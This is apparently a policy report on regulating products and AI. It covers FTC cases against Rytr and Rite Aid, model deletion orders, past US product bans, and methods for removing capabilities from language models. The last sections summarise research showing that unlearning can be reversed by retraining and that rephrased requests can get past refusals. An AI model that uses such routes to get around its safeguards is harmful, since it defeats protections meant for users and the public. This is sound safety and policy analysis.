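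*Sony* protects a capability that has substantial lawful uses, but a supplier that encourages unlawful uses can be liable under *Grokster*. Rytr would have a good defence under both, because drafting honest reviews is at least a plausible use of its tool and the FTC quoted no advertisement that invited subscribers to fake them. An AI company that advertised its tool as a way to produce a hundred five-star reviews in a morning would be in Grokster's position, even if some customers wrote honest reviews.

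The comparison is limited, partly because Congress wrote a balancing test into the law on unfair practices. A product with some lawful use can still be unfair if its harm outweighs its benefit, but *Sony* requires no such weighing. Sony also had no contact with most buyers after the sale and could not see what they recorded, whereas Rytr ran its tool on its own service and kept records of how many reviews each subscriber generated. An online AI company can therefore learn of misuse and close one account without removing the feature for everyone. This makes it easier to prove that the company knew about the misuse, but harder to justify banning the whole feature.

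### The case for the original order

Consumer Reports (2024), the American consumer organisation, supported the Rytr order because of the tool's design. It argued that the tool needed so little input that by far its most likely use was to mass-produce misleading reviews. A tool for honest reviewers would ask about their experience, but Rytr's accepted a few words and invented the rest. It would therefore save much more time for someone who did not care about the truth than for someone who corrected every invented claim about the dog shampoo.

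The lack of a published fake review is also weaker evidence than the dissenters suggested. A review on a shopping site does not show which program wrote it, so an agency that must trace one to its source will seldom be able to act, however common the practice is. This kind of problem is why the law covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury. It is hard to imagine an honest purpose for 39,200 reviews of imitation handbags in one month, or how one person could have tried that many bags.

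The older cases also give the majority some support. Holyoak cited a decision against a maker of punchboards that were "designed and used primarily" for lotteries. "Primarily" is a looser standard than the FTC's 2025 position that a product with a legitimate use cannot be inherently deceptive. Under the looser standard, Rytr might have lost if most drafts were fraudulent. The ban was also modest, covering only one of the 43 tools. MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr* reports that the FTC described the case to TechNet, a critic of the settlement, as "narrowly focused" on facts such as the number of reviews.

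Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the FTC had not made clear how the review tool differed from the rest of Rytr's product. The same model that writes a false review can write a false product description. The best answer to this objection is the volume of reviews, but that volume reflects the behavior of heavy users and Rytr's failure to limit them. The original case therefore supported some remedy better than it supported a twenty-year ban.

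The FTC still pursues fake reviews. About half an hour after it announced the end of the Rytr order, it said it had warned ten companies about possible breaches of the federal rule on fake reviews, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets the two announcements as a move from policing the technology to policing the people who publish the reviews. The FTC also continues to act against companies that lie about their AI. Mufarrige gave the example of Workado, which advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with 98.3 per cent accuracy. In the company's own tests, the software had been 53.2 per cent accurate on non-academic writing, about the same as chance.

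### Rite Aid and facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system compared customers with tens of thousands of pictures of people Rite Aid suspected of crimes. Many of the pictures were poor images from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches and sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country. Employees who trusted these alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police or accused them of theft in front of their families.

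The FTC alleged failures at almost every stage:

- Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, or ask its vendors whether they had.
- It let staff add low-quality pictures, which made false matches more likely.
- It did not keep track of how often the system was wrong, or consider whether it was wrong more often for some groups. False matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.
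- It did not train employees properly. When a newer system let them report a "bad match", and even required it, Rite Aid did not make sure that they did.

The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition "for surveillance purposes" for five years. Because the order applies to only one company, vendors can still sell the technology and rival chains can still install it. During the ban, Rite Aid may not use even an accurate system to catch thieves in its shops.

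The order sets conditions on other biometric systems, which identify people by features such as the voice. If Rite Aid uses one to track customers or flag them as security risks, it must have comprehensive safeguards against the kinds of harm in the complaint and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. It must post clear notices, tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of an alert, and answer complaints in writing. It must delete biometric information within five years. Independent assessors check its data security, and its chief executive must certify each year that the company is following the order.

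The order is a good example of fencing-in. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition, which it had already misused, and set conditions on its use of similar technologies. Without those conditions, the company could have made the same mistakes with a system that recognises voices. Banning all biometric systems would have stopped some that it might run properly.

The factors that appeals courts use to judge such terms also favour the FTC here. The harm alleged against Rite Aid was serious and went on for eight years, and the carelessness could easily carry over to another system. The FTC had also issued an order against the company in 2010, which it charged Rite Aid with breaching, though that order concerned data security.

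Rite Aid's experience with the "bad match" button suggests why facial recognition needed more than conditions. Safeguards of this kind depend on what employees do every day, and Rite Aid had not got its employees to follow a simple existing rule. An inspector can easily check whether the cameras run facial recognition, but would have trouble checking whether guards in hundreds of shops doubt an alert before they act on it. The five-year limit keeps the ban from outlasting the reasons for it.

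The case for a remedy is also simpler than in *Rytr*. Rite Aid ran the system itself, and its own employees confronted the customers, so the FTC did not have to argue that the company had given others the means to do harm. All three commissioners then in office voted for the settlement.

### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC also ordered Rite Aid to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. The agency had introduced this remedy, called model deletion, in 2019. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well on the training data. The model then works without the data, so a company that has to destroy only the data can keep the model and most of what it gained from the data.

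Some of the data may also remain in the model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text, word for word, from OpenAI's ChatGPT. A model can also reveal inferences about people, such as their health or sexual orientation, even if it never contained their data.

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users under false pretences and used it to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. The company had to delete the information and any algorithms that originated from it "in whole or in part". An order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage service, followed in 2021. Everalbum had trained a facial recognition model on users' photographs while misleading them about their control over this, and had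 kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The order required it to destroy the model as well as the photographs.

The FTC obtained similar terms from the company behind Weight Watchers in 2022, over data about children, and from the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023. Several companies that trade in browsing or location data followed in 2024 and January 2025. Ring, however, could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. In 2023, Amazon settled charges that it had unlawfully kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices. It had to stop using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but it did not have to destroy any existing model.

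### Disproportionate deletion

Wilf-Townsend objects to the words "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data requires the entire model to be destroyed. He accepts that the orders up to 2025 were plausibly proportionate. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised tools whose value came largely from the data they had taken, so destroying the tools roughly cancelled the gain.

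Large language models are different because each work is usually a tiny share of the training text. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 13 trillion tokens. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million, or 0.000009 per cent of the total. If the use of Shakespeare had been unlawful, a "no bad bytes" order would destroy a model that cost an estimated $78 million to train, although its ability to write software or translate documents owes almost nothing to the plays. Unlawful use of a single 500-word blog post would have the same effect, even though the post is about one part in 20 billion by Wilf-Townsend's rule of thumb for counting tokens.

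The FTC and its supporters often call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement ordinarily makes a wrongdoer give up the profit from the wrong, which a court has to estimate, but deletion requires no such estimate. Wilf-Townsend therefore thinks that neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement supports destroying a large model over a small amount of data.

He is more worried about private lawsuits than about the FTC, which can choose its cases. The New York Times, for instance, has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. A newspaper whose articles total many millions of words may have a substantial claim. But if the same remedy were available to the writer of a single blog post, they could threaten the company's existence and demand a settlement far larger than any loss they had suffered.

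Wilf-Townsend would keep deletion as a remedy, but he proposes that a court first ask roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Deletion is usually appropriate if most of the value comes from that data. If very little does, the court should order deletion only for some further reason, such as a deliberate violation or serious continuing harm to the plaintiff. The court should also consider whether a filter, further training or unlearning would solve the problem.

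He draws a parallel with the law on buildings. When someone builds a few inches over a neighbour's boundary by honest mistake, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land. They are much less forgiving if the builder knew where the boundary was.

Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, doubts the first step of Wilf-Townsend's test. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on privacy or on a data set, and the test would make that valuation necessary again. He answers that a court rarely needs a precise figure. It may be impossible to say how much one John Irving novel contributed to GPT-4, but it was clearly not much. This answer works when the data's contribution is clearly very small or very large. It is less convincing for a model that a company first trains on lawful general text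 and then adapts with unlawful medical records, because that small amount of data may be what customers pay for.

### Tainted data and harmful use

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, legal scholar Christina Lee argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. The FTC ordered deletion in cases like Everalbum's because of where the data came from, and in Rite Aid's also because of the harm the system did in the shops. Lee compares the second kind of order to a product recall, which removes a dangerous product from the market whether or not its maker did anything wrong.

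What a company may do after a deletion order depends on why the agency objected to the model. A firm might train a face-matching model on stolen photographs, delete it under an order, and then build an equally good one from photographs it has paid for. The firm has complied if the agency objected to the stolen photographs, but it has evaded the order if the agency objected to shops using the model to harass innocent customers, because the new model continues that harm. An agency should therefore state which problem it is trying to solve. If the problem is a harmful use, it should also consider whether a remedy short of destruction would work. Lee points out that recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to a complete stop on production with refunds.

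The distinction is likely to matter more as other authorities adopt the remedy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide for litigators, courts and policymakers, recommends data deletion and disgorgement, among other remedies, for harms from social media and AI chatbots. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the main complaint is usually about what it said, and its training data may have been lawful. An authority seeking deletion would then have to justify it as it would a recall, with evidence of a repeated, dangerous defect.

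Lee's second objection is that deletion may affect the wrong companies in the supply chain. One company may collect the data, a second train a general model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the finished product. Deleting the product may leave the company that broke the law untouched, while deleting the general model may harm hundreds of businesses that use it for unrelated purposes. Lee would accept deleting the general model where the offence is egregious or the possible harm very great, but thinks most cases will not qualify.

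The first problem could arise under the Rite Aid order, which required the company to tell third parties to delete the pictures they had received and anything they had developed from them. A vendor's general face-matching model, trained on other people's photographs, would fall outside that requirement, and the vendor could sell it to another chain. Open-weight models are even harder to reach with an order. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order requiring Meta to delete its LLaMA model would not bind the many people who already have copies.

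### Deletion as a deterrent

Supporters of deletion care more about making violations unprofitable than about matching the gain exactly. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented because Google kept the improvements to its algorithms that came from the data. If the fine is smaller than the value of those improvements, breaking the law is profitable, and the company can keep earning from them after it pays. Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wrote that deletion should show companies that illegal data collection is "not worth it".

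Model deletion also became more attractive to the FTC in 2021, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency could not use one of its main legal powers to make companies hand over past profits. Kaminski suggests that the commissioners may have been developing deletion as a replacement. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still order deletion after the ruling because it prevents future use of the model and does not transfer money.

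Deterrence can justify a penalty larger than the harm, because agencies do not catch every violator. If they catch one in ten, and a blogger would have charged $100 for the use of a post, a $1,000 penalty would remove the incentive to take it without paying. Destroying a $78 million model is 78,000 times as severe, and no realistic estimate of the chance of getting caught would justify that. Developers also cannot check the origin of every item in a collection of trillions of words, so destroying models would punish careful companies along with reckless ones. The threat might persuade some not to build useful models at all.

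The argument for deletion is much stronger against a company that built its product mainly on data it knew it was not allowed to have, as the FTC alleged of Cambridge Analytica. A fine would have to be very large to deter such a company as well as deletion does, and ordering deletion spares the agency from guessing the right amount. If only a small share of a general model's training data was unlawful, a fine proportionate to the violation would deter about as well, and users would keep the model.

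A private plaintiff who wins an order to delete a model can sell the company permission to keep it, which may save a valuable model. An agency can hardly accept money to let a lawbreaker continue, so a mistaken deletion order is harder to correct by bargaining. The agency should therefore take particular care before it asks for deletion.

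## What earlier product bans achieved

The FTC's orders against AI companies are recent and bind few firms, so they give little evidence of whether taking away a product reduces harm. American bans on physical goods have a longer record. Courts overturned bans on electric shock devices, small powerful magnets and asbestos, and the agencies spent years trying to restore them. A ban on radio scanners that could pick up mobile phone calls survived, but people evaded it until the phones changed.

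### One use of a shock device

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe developmental and behavioural disabilities. Some bang their heads or bite themselves so badly that they have suffered brain injuries or gone blind. The centre treats about a fifth of its patients with a device that gives an electric shock to the skin when they hurt themselves or attack others. It makes the devices itself, and no other American facility uses them for this purpose. Other practitioners use shock devices to help people quit smoking, alcohol or drugs.

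In *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned electric shock devices intended to treat self-injury or aggression. It found risks of burns, tissue damage, depression and post-traumatic stress, and no good evidence of a lasting benefit. The ban applied to this use rather than to all devices that can give shocks. The FDA left devices for other purposes, such as quitting smoking, on the market because their risks and benefits differ. A smoker usually controls the device and can tell a doctor if something is wrong, while many people with severe disabilities can do neither.

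The centre and some patients' families challenged the ban under two statutes. One lets the FDA ban a device that presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" if better labelling cannot solve the problem. The other bars the FDA from interfering when a health practitioner prescribes or administers a "legally marketed device" for any condition. This protects off-label use, in which a doctor uses a device to treat a condition the FDA never approved it for.

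The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FDA's ban on shock devices for aggression by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), Judge Sentelle reasoned that the devices were legally marketed because companies could still sell them for smoking. Since doctors may use a legally marketed device for any condition, he concluded, the FDA could not stop them from using this one for aggression. The FDA had argued that the statute defines a "device" as an instrument together with a particular use, which would make a shock device for aggression a different device from one for smoking. The majority answered that the definition concerns the physical object, and that contact lenses are one device although they correct both nearsightedness and farsightedness.

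The FDA also argued that an agency with the power to ban a device completely must have the smaller power to ban one of its uses. Sentelle rejected this because the law can limit a smaller power without limiting the greater one. For example, a state may choose not to elect its judges, but if it holds elections, it may not keep voters ignorant of the candidates' views. The US attorney general may ban all uses of certain drugs but may not forbid particular uses that a state accepts as legitimate medicine. A complete ban on shock devices would have been lawful because doctors would have had no legally marketed device to prescribe. By banning one use, the FDA was choosing between treatments, a choice Congress had left to doctors.

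The FDA can also "restrict" a device, for instance by requiring a licensed practitioner to authorise its sale or use, as with a prescription drug. The majority held that this power did not cover the shock rule, because a restriction sets conditions under which people can still buy or use a device, while a ban stops them. Requiring a prescription would probably have changed little at the Rotenberg centre, because Massachusetts already required several practitioners, a peer review committee, a human rights committee and a state court to approve the treatment.

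Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented. He asked why Congress would force the FDA either to "abolish a highly beneficial use" or to tolerate a dangerous one. He thought a device could be legally marketed for one purpose and not another, since the FDA already regulates devices by their intended use. For example, some devices that pass a weak current through the head need much stricter approval to treat depression than to treat insomnia. He also pointed out that a complete ban would interfere with doctors, and with the states that regulate them, at least as much as a partial one.

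Srinivasan relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He did not claim that the FDA's reading was the only possible one. The US Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, so an agency that wants to ban one use of a product now has a greater need for explicit wording in the statute. Srinivasan's practical argument is still strong, because under the majority's reading the FDA could have protected the centre's residents only by also taking the devices away from smokers. The duty in *Jacob Siegel* to consider less drastic means doesn't help when an agency has no power to use them.

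The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2021, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021). A year later, Congress changed the law, adopting the reading that the majority had rejected. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Banned devices*, the FDA can now ban a device for "one or more intended uses", and such a device is not legally marketed when it is intended for a banned use.

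The FDA proposed the ban again in *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024). The agency had found little new scientific evidence and explained that the main change since 2020 was in the law. It put the cost at no more than $9.17 million a year, mostly for moving residents elsewhere. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the agency planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. It had not done so by the end of that month, according to JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*. The centre could still use the devices ten years after the FDA first proposed the ban.

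One facility makes and uses all of the devices, so the delay did not come from difficulty in finding them. A ban on one use of a common product would be harder to enforce. A doctor could buy a shock device sold for smokers and use it on an aggressive patient, and the FDA would have to prove what the device was intended for. Such disputes are more likely with software, because a company can change a product's stated purpose without changing the product.

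### Small, powerful magnets

From about 2009, American shops sold sets of 100 to 200 magnetic balls, each about five millimetres across, as desk toys and puzzles for adults. If a child swallows two, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine, cut off its blood supply and tear it. Teenagers also swallowed them by accident while using them as imitation piercings.

A safety standard already covered magnets in toys for children under 14. A loose magnet had to be too large to swallow or have a flux index, a measure of its strength, of 50 or less. The magnetic balls had an index of 400 to 500, so companies could sell them only to customers 14 or older. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, first warned companies not to market sets of them to children. Some companies added labels and limited their marketing, but children continued to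 get hurt.

In May 2012 the commission ordered the 13 leading distributors of magnet sets to report what they knew about the dangers, and by July ten had agreed to stop importing and selling the sets. It brought complaints against the other three, and two later settled. Only Zen Magnets was still selling sets when the commission issued a rule in October 2014 that applied the toy standard's limits on size and strength to sets for adults.

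Zen sued, and the Tenth Circuit struck down the rule. Judge Ebel's opinion in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016) found two main faults in the commission's estimate of injuries. The estimate used data only up to June 2012, before most distributors had left the market, and so ignored the fall in injuries that followed. About 90 per cent of the injury reports it counted only "possibly" involved the magnet sets. The court also found that the commission had not properly considered the magnets' value for teaching and research. Because the commission's basic findings were inadequate, the court did not decide whether the rule was "the least burdensome requirement" that adequately reduced the risk, as the statute requires.

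The commission issued a new rule in 2022 that covers more products than the first, including magnetic jewellery, but exempts magnets sold only to teachers, researchers, professionals and industry for their work. The commission estimated that injuries from the magnets cost society $51.8 million a year, while the rule would cost $2 million to $35 million. The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Moritz.

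The injury figures before, during and after the first rule do not come from a single consistent series.

| Period | Sale of magnet sets | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to June 2012 | Widespread | 610 a year in emergency rooms |
| July 2012 to December 2013 | Most large distributors had stopped | About 510 a year in emergency rooms |
| October 2014 to November 2016 | First rule issued, then cancelled | No comparable estimate |
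| 2017 to 2021 | Sets back on the market | More than 700 a year treated by medical professionals |

The figure of 510 follows from Ebel's calculation that injuries fell by about 100 a year. For the last period, the commission counted only injuries from magnets it could clearly identify as covered by the new rule, which includes more products. The table therefore cannot show that injuries rose from 510 to 700.

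Calls to poison centres cover the missing years. Middelberg and colleagues (2021) found in *Magnet Injuries in Children* that the average number of calls per year fell by 33 per cent from 2008–2011 to 2012–2017, then rose by 444 per cent in 2018–2019. The calls involved many kinds of magnet, and some of the children were not seriously injured. *Esophagogastric Fistula*, a medical case report, cites a study that also found more magnet ingestions at a large children's hospital in 2017–2020, after the rule had ended.

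The 2014 rule cannot have caused the first fall in injuries, which began two years earlier. The fall is better evidence that the commission's campaign to get distributors to stop selling worked, though even that effect is hard to measure. Sales fell by more than 95 per cent, from 2.7 million sets in 2009–2012 to fewer than 25,000 a year, but estimated emergency room visits fell by only about a sixth. Many families still had sets at home, and the commission expected a set to last about a year. Some of the injuries probably came from other magnets. *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, another case report, cites more than 3,000 magnet ingestions of all kinds in 2012, about five times the commission's yearly estimate for the sets.

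Injuries rose again after 2016, once the sets returned, which strengthens the case that availability mattered. Warnings to parents might explain the earlier fall but not this rise. The industry groups that challenged the 2022 rule argued that this was only a correlation and that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind. Moritz answered that magnet ingestions began to rise in 2017, before the general increase. This timing makes the groups' explanation less likely but does not exclude other causes, such as a new fashion for the toys. The court had to decide only whether the commission had enough evidence for its rule, not what caused the rise. A stronger test would compare similar places with and without a ban, but the American rules applied to the whole country.

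### Scanners and cellular calls

Early mobile phones sent conversations as ordinary analogue radio signals. Anyone nearby could listen with a scanner, a radio that searches many frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. Hobbyists mostly used scanners to listen to police, fire service and aircraft radio. In the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, Congress made it a crime to listen to cellular calls, but a scanner only receives signals, so neither callers nor police could tell that someone was listening.

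Congress therefore also restricted the equipment. The Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, to deny approval to scanners that could receive cellular frequencies. The ban also covered scanners that a user could "readily" alter to receive those frequencies and scanners with decoders for digital calls. From 26 April 1994, companies could no longer make such scanners in the United States or import them for use there.

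The restriction was narrow. Scanners could still receive police, aircraft and most other signals, and hobbyists lost only the frequencies that carried private conversations. Few capability restrictions can separate harmful from lawful uses so neatly. This one could because the FCC had already assigned cellular calls their own frequencies.

The ban on readily altered scanners addressed an obvious workaround. Some manufacturers had blocked the cellular frequencies with a single diode, and hobbyists' guides explained which one to cut. Under the FCC's rules, a scanner counted as readily altered if the owner could restore the blocked frequencies by cutting or adding a simple part, replacing a plug-in chip or reprogramming a chip. Manufacturers therefore had to consider what changes a customer with basic skills and a soldering iron might make.

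Three gaps remained. People could keep, use and resell scanners made before the deadline. Skilled owners could still make more difficult alterations. Some scanners also picked up cellular calls while tuned to another frequency, because of the way their circuits mixed signals. In 1999 the FCC required manufacturers to protect better against this stray reception and to build the tuning circuits so that trying to alter them would probably break the scanner.

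Nobody knows how many people kept listening, because eavesdropping was hard to detect, which had also made the 1986 law hard to enforce. The best-known case became public only because the listeners came forward. In December 1996, a Florida couple used a scanner to record a conference call between Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, and other Republican leaders, one of whom was on a mobile phone. They gave the tape to a Democratic congressman, and newspapers published its contents. The couple pleaded guilty to intercepting the call and paid fines of $500 each.

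Eavesdropping on mobile calls with scanners largely ended when phone companies replaced their analogue networks. From February 2008, the FCC let companies switch off their remaining analogue cellular networks. Digital calls sound like noise on an ordinary scanner, and if they are encrypted, even a listener with a decoder needs the key. Researchers later broke a cipher that protected many digital calls, but this took much more skill than cutting a diode in a scanner. Encryption also protected callers from old, altered and foreign scanners, which the ban could not reliably reach. The ban probably reduced casual listening before the switch to digital, though no figures show by how much.

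### Asbestos and the least burdensome rule

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat and causes cancer when people breathe it in. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to ban most products containing asbestos, in stages over several years. The law allowed the EPA to act against an unreasonable risk, but only with the "least burdensome" requirement that gave adequate protection.

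The Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The EPA had compared the ban only with no further regulation, although the Toxic Substances Control Act listed several milder measures, including warning labels and limits on particular uses. The court held that the EPA had to consider these measures first, starting with the least burdensome, and could choose a ban only after showing that none of them would give enough protection.

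The judges also objected to the cost of saving each life. The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million a life. The judges noted that toothpicks would probably kill more people over the same period than the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. Most of the lives that the EPA expected to save depended on replacing asbestos brakes, but the judges said the agency had not properly considered whether cars with other brakes might have more accidents.

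The court was right to object that a ban does harm if it moves people to a more dangerous substitute. The duty to examine every milder measure was much harder to satisfy. Under *Jacob Siegel*, an agency has to consider a milder remedy, and a court then largely defers to its choice. Under *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the EPA had to prove that each milder measure would fail, often without having tried it. For the next 25 years, the EPA did not use its power under the same law to ban another chemical already on the market.

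American industry nearly stopped using asbestos anyway. US consumption fell from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 1,000 tonnes a year by the mid-2010s. Workplace limits, narrower bans, public fear and lawsuits by people with asbestos diseases all contributed, and the lawsuits bankrupted many manufacturers. This decline makes the ban look less necessary than its supporters believed, but it came too late for many workers. Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so courts were compensating people for harm that an earlier restriction could have prevented.

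Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The EPA now ignores costs when it decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If the chemical does, the EPA must restrict it enough to remove that risk, but considers costs when choosing between restrictions.

In March 2024, the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Imports for making chlorine had to stop almost at once, but the EPA gave factories at least five years to replace their asbestos equipment, and some up to twelve. Companies depend on chlorine to disinfect drinking water, so a sudden ban might have caused other harm. Opponents challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had cancelled the first ban. In June 2025, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan in July, so the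 rule stayed in force and the court still had to decide the challenge.

### Why goods are easier to control than software

The magnet campaign worked quickly because a few companies imported and distributed nearly all the sets. The commission could find those companies, order them to report, and check whether sales had fallen. Every new set had to come from a factory and reach customers through a distributor, and the sets already in people's homes gradually broke or got lost. Software differs on each point, but an AI service that runs on a company's own computers differs much less than an open-weight model that people can download.

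| What makes goods controllable | AI service on a company's computers | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities can count units | The company can count its users and requests | Nobody can reliably count the copies |
| Goods pass through a few importers and distributors | The company controls access, and app shops and payment firms can help | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Making another unit takes time and materials | A competitor needs a model of its own or a downloaded one | Another copy takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
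| Old units wear out | The company can switch off an old version at once | Copies do not wear out |

A ban can work better for a service that runs on the company's own computers than for goods. The FCC left old scanners in people's homes, but an AI company can remove a feature from every account on the same day. But customers can switch just as fast to a competitor in another country, whose service doesn't go through customs inspection.

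The first publisher of a downloadable model is the only obvious target for a ban, which has to take effect before publication to do much good. After that, the distributors are websites and individuals, who can replace a deleted copy far more easily than Zen Magnets could replace a shipment. An authority can still pursue companies that charge for access to the model, since they need customers and a way to collect payment.

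Inspectors also need a way to test whether a product falls under a ban. They can measure the size and strength of a magnetic ball and get the same answer each time, and they can check a scanner by tuning it to the cellular frequencies. An AI model may refuse a request in one wording and carry it out in another, so a failed attempt does not prove that it lacks the ability. The FCC faced a simple version of this problem when it had to decide which scanners a user could readily alter. It could examine the circuits and list the easy alterations, but there are practically unlimited ways to rephrase a request to an AI model.

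Later radios show how software can weaken even a ban on equipment. Around 2012, hobbyists discovered that by downloading a program, they could turn a television tuner costing about $20 into a receiver for a very wide range of frequencies, including those of the old cellular networks.

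## Whether a capability can be removed from a model

The Federal Communications Commission could keep mobile phone calls off new scanners because engineers knew which circuits received them. Nobody can identify the weights that let an AI model describe a virus or draw a naked body. Training spreads a capability across many of a model's weights, and the same weights help with other tasks. An order to remove a capability can work only if the developer can remove it and an inspector can check that it is gone.

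Experiments so far only partly support the assumption that a capability can be removed from a model. Developers can keep some specialised knowledge out of a model if they act before or during training. Once a model has learned something, the available methods mostly make the knowledge harder to access without removing it, and people who can alter the model can often restore access with little effort.

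### Four methods

A language model acquires most of its abilities in a first stage called pretraining, by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. In data filtering, the developer defines an unwanted subject, builds a program to recognise it, deletes the documents the program flags from that collection and trains the model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, searched each document for words from a list of biological terms. In the more selective version of their filter, a small language model then judged whether each document with at least two of those words was hazardous or ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

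Unlearning starts with a trained model. The developer collects one set of texts on the unwanted subject and another on subjects worth keeping. The developer then trains the model further, changing its weights to disrupt how it processes the first set while keeping its processing of the second close to the original.

Refusal training also changes the weights of a finished model. The developer trains it on forbidden requests, each paired with a refusal, until it declines similar requests that were not in the training examples.

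Input and output filters can block content they detect as forbidden without changing the model. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user.

| Method | What the developer changes | What happens to the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training text | The model does not learn it, unless it can piece it together from what remains |
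| Unlearning | The weights of a trained model | It seems to disappear, but retraining usually restores it |
| Refusal training | The weights of a trained model | It remains, and the model declines to use it |
| Input and output filters | Software around the model | It remains unchanged |

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of particular training material, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They classify most "unlearning" of generative models as suppression. The term could therefore mislead a judge, who might order a company to make its model unlearn something without realizing that the model could still contain it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model.

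### Unlearning after training

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) raised early hopes for unlearning. The benchmark, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the project cost more than $200,000. The questions cover related knowledge that a weapon-maker would also need, because a public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers.

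Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, CUT, now better known as RMU (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026). It greatly lowered the models' scores on the benchmark and mostly preserved their general abilities. Li and colleagues tried to recover the lost knowledge and failed. They intended the method for models that stay on a company's own computers, and suggested that the company could keep an unaltered version for approved researchers.

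Later tests were less encouraging. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, describes one in which researchers raised an unlearned model's score on the biology questions to 64.7 per cent, slightly above its score of 64.4 per cent before unlearning. They did this without changing any weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), retraining recovered more than 88 per cent of what models had supposedly lost in rigorous tests of leading methods.

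Newer methods resist retraining better. In an experiment reported in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing among four options. After retraining on 60 samples of the removed material, accuracy rose to 63 per cent. With an added step meant to make the removal more durable, accuracy after retraining was only 36 per cent. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also reports less recovery with an improved method, although recovery still increased when the retraining data contained more of the target material. These are useful gains, but 60 samples is a mild test compared with the hundreds of millions of tokens that researchers have used against filtered models.

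### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never seen hazardous text would be harder to corrupt. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, that differed only in how the training data was filtered. The stricter filter used only a word list and removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents.

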